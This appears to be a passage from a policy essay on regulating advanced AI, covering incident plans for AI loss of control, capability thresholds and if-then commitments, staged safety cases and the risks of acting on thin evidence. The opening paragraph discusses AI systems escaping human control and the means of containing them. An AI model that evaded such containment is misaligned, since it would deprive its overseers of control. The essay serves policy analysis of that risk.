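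A response plan helps only while a response is still possible, so *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives priority to preserving the physical and institutional means of containing an AI system, however capable it becomes. Society would also need to withstand the containment, which might mean shutting down infrastructure that people depend on. The paper considers this more tractable than slowing AI development or solving alignment. That may be optimistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. If these efforts worked, they would make some otherwise irreversible catastrophes recoverable, even when no warning came.

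Capability thresholds can trigger tighter safety rules without an accident. A developer or regulator decides in advance that stricter duties will apply if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this idea, calls such promises "if-then commitments". People can agree to one while disagreeing about whether the danger is close. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security and safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. This shifted the burden of proof slightly, since uncertainty about the danger was enough to trigger the protection.

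The threshold for government action should depend on the kind of harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Policies on jobs and wages can often wait for measurable effects, because governments can usually make up for a late response to unemployment.

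Voluntary thresholds are easy to abandon. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve a collective problem alone. A legal threshold would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

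Governments could also introduce safety cases for AI in stages. At first, a developer might only have to submit its argument that a model is safe and list the gaps in its evidence. Some years later, the regulator would have to accept the argument before the developer could train or use a model above a threshold. Weak early cases would let developers and regulators learn how to write and check them while nobody could demonstrate that a much more capable model was safe.

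The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked in a similar way. It began with partial cuts in the most damaging chemicals, and governments strengthened it to a full phase-out three years later. Britain, by contrast, did not develop its safety reports for onshore plants into the stricter offshore regime until Piper Alpha burned. An AI law should therefore set a date for its own tightening, because otherwise it may take a disaster to bring about the second stage. Even a date in a statute can be waived, as the 737 MAX exemption showed. A weak safety case can also create false confidence, especially if the company is allowed to advertise that the government has received it.

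### The cost of acting on thin evidence

Strict rules for AI would delay useful things, possibly including medicines, and could restrict the wrong models. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend changing both what a threshold measures and its value when the technology changes. For example, a threshold based on the computing power used in training would miss a small model that better methods had made dangerous.

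They also argue that good evidence doesn't have to come from past harm. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. But physicists understood the bomb far better than anyone understands how a future AI system will behave, so predictions about AI deserve less confidence. The internet's insecure design shows how early choices can become permanent, but that risk also applies to bad early rules.

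Acting early and then changing course also has drawbacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that starting and stopping programmes as forecasts shift is costly and favours more consistent competitors. Several false alarms could also make officials slower to believe the next warning. A government could also abuse any emergency powers it held over AI.

Much of the disagreement is about how to treat a small chance of an enormous loss. On the illustrative figures, waiting four more years for better evidence carries an 18% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, which almost anyone would find unacceptable. If the yearly risk were one hundredth as large, the chance would be 0.2%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would still mean about 16 million expected deaths, so supporters of early action think that even a low estimate justifies expensive rules.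 Sceptics distrust this reasoning because it would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imagined danger that was large enough.

The possibility of an irreversible AI accident favours early regulation, because governments can relax an excessive rule later. This argument holds only if they do revisit their rules. The National Institutes of Health revisited its DNA guidelines, but American reactor rules went decades without a general overhaul. An early AI rule would be easier to defend if the law that created it also funded research into the danger and required the regulator to publish, every two years or so, its reasons for keeping, tightening or dropping each requirement.
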